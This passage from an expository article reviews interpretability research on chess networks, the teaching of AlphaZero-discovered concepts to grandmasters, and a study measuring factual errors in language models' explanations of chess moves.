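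The final layers also made some choices worse. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had selected the winning move but the complete network played a different one. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Yet when the researchers gave the network the positions after both moves, its value estimate was better for the winning move in 97 percent of cases.

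To find out why, the researchers measured which concepts each layer favoured, such as king safety and threats. The late layers increasingly favoured safer concepts over aggressive ones. When the researchers shifted the activations against these preferences, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the intervention changed the network's moves.

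The researchers think the network's preference for safety is sensible in most positions, but they had selected puzzles in which caution was a mistake. Their results therefore don't show that the network would play better if it gave safety less weight. A learned evaluation can adjust to the position far better than Shannon's formula, but in some of these puzzles it still applied a generally good preference where it was wrong. In actual play, Leela's search would correct some of these mistakes.

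### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

These studies looked for ideas that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people lacked. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each one, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for the sparsest set of weights v such that

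v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in a rejected line)

at every step. A set of weights that meets this condition describes something that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of. (The inequality is reversed for things the line avoids.) The method needs no human label, but many of the results apply to only one position or repeat familiar ideas.

The researchers therefore filtered the concepts twice. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept the concept only if the training helped that version with new examples, which removed 97.6 percent. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because activations from human games could describe those concepts as well as activations from AlphaZero's games, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original concepts.

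Four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders, then tried to learn some of these concepts. They first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

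| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreated it to e3. Players know this trick, but the reason for it here was unusual. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a loss of three points on Shannon's scale, and stands better because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7. A fixed penalty for the pawn move could not capture this, because the move's importance depends on a sacrifice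 that may never happen.

The scores suggest that the grandmasters learned something, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's statistics imply. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is too small to be consistent with their own counts. If eight concepts improved, two got worse and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

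The experiment also had no comparison group that took both tests without studying AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. They think this is less likely with players who already search for unusual ideas, but a comparison group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts would have tested this explanation. The scoring may have missed some learning, since grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second test and then chose another.

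Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to name. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. The concept in the bishop puzzle was related to Stockfish's space term, but nobody could have reconstructed it from that term. The grandmasters therefore had to learn the concepts from examples.

### Putting an evaluation into words

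Most players need an explanation in words, and language models can now write one for any move. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng et al., 2026) tested whether such explanations are correct. Six models explained 325 moves to an imagined player of intermediate strength. Four of them did this both with and without chess tools, including Stockfish's evaluation and simple checks of where the pieces stood and what they attacked.

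The researchers used another language model, GPT-5.4, to split each explanation into small claims and check them with the same kind of tools. One explanation contained three claims about a queen move to e4: that it centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to enter Black's position along the e-file. The first claim was true, but the queen did not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

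Without tools, 22.0 percent of GPT-5.4's own claims were wrong, compared with 9.2 percent with them. Tools lowered the error rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, from 10.8 to 7.5 percent. The real error rates may be higher, because the checking method missed 21 percent of a small set of errors that four experienced players had all confidently identified.

Tools made a much larger difference to whether GPT-5.4 could tell good moves from bad ones. Among 265 clear cases, 41 moves were mistakes. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, only about five of which were mistakes. With tools, it criticised all 41 mistakes and wrongly criticised two other moves. Because Stockfish had supplied the verdict, this shows that the model could report an evaluation correctly but doesn't show that it could judge the position itself.

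Explaining the verdict was harder. For 125 of the moves, the researchers had lists of the ideas that expert annotators considered important. GPT-5.4 mentioned 44.6 percent of these ideas without tools and 44.0 percent with tools. Two other models improved considerably with tools, but the best result, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only 60.9 percent.

These figures probably understate what the models covered. In a sample where human readers found 41 to 47 percent of the experts' ideas, the checking method found 33 percent. It also gave no credit for good ideas that the annotator had not mentioned. Newer models may also do better. But none of this explains why GPT-5.4 covered no more of the experts' ideas after it gained access to Stockfish. The engine's score showed that a move was bad, but the model still had to work out which of the many true facts about the position made it bad.
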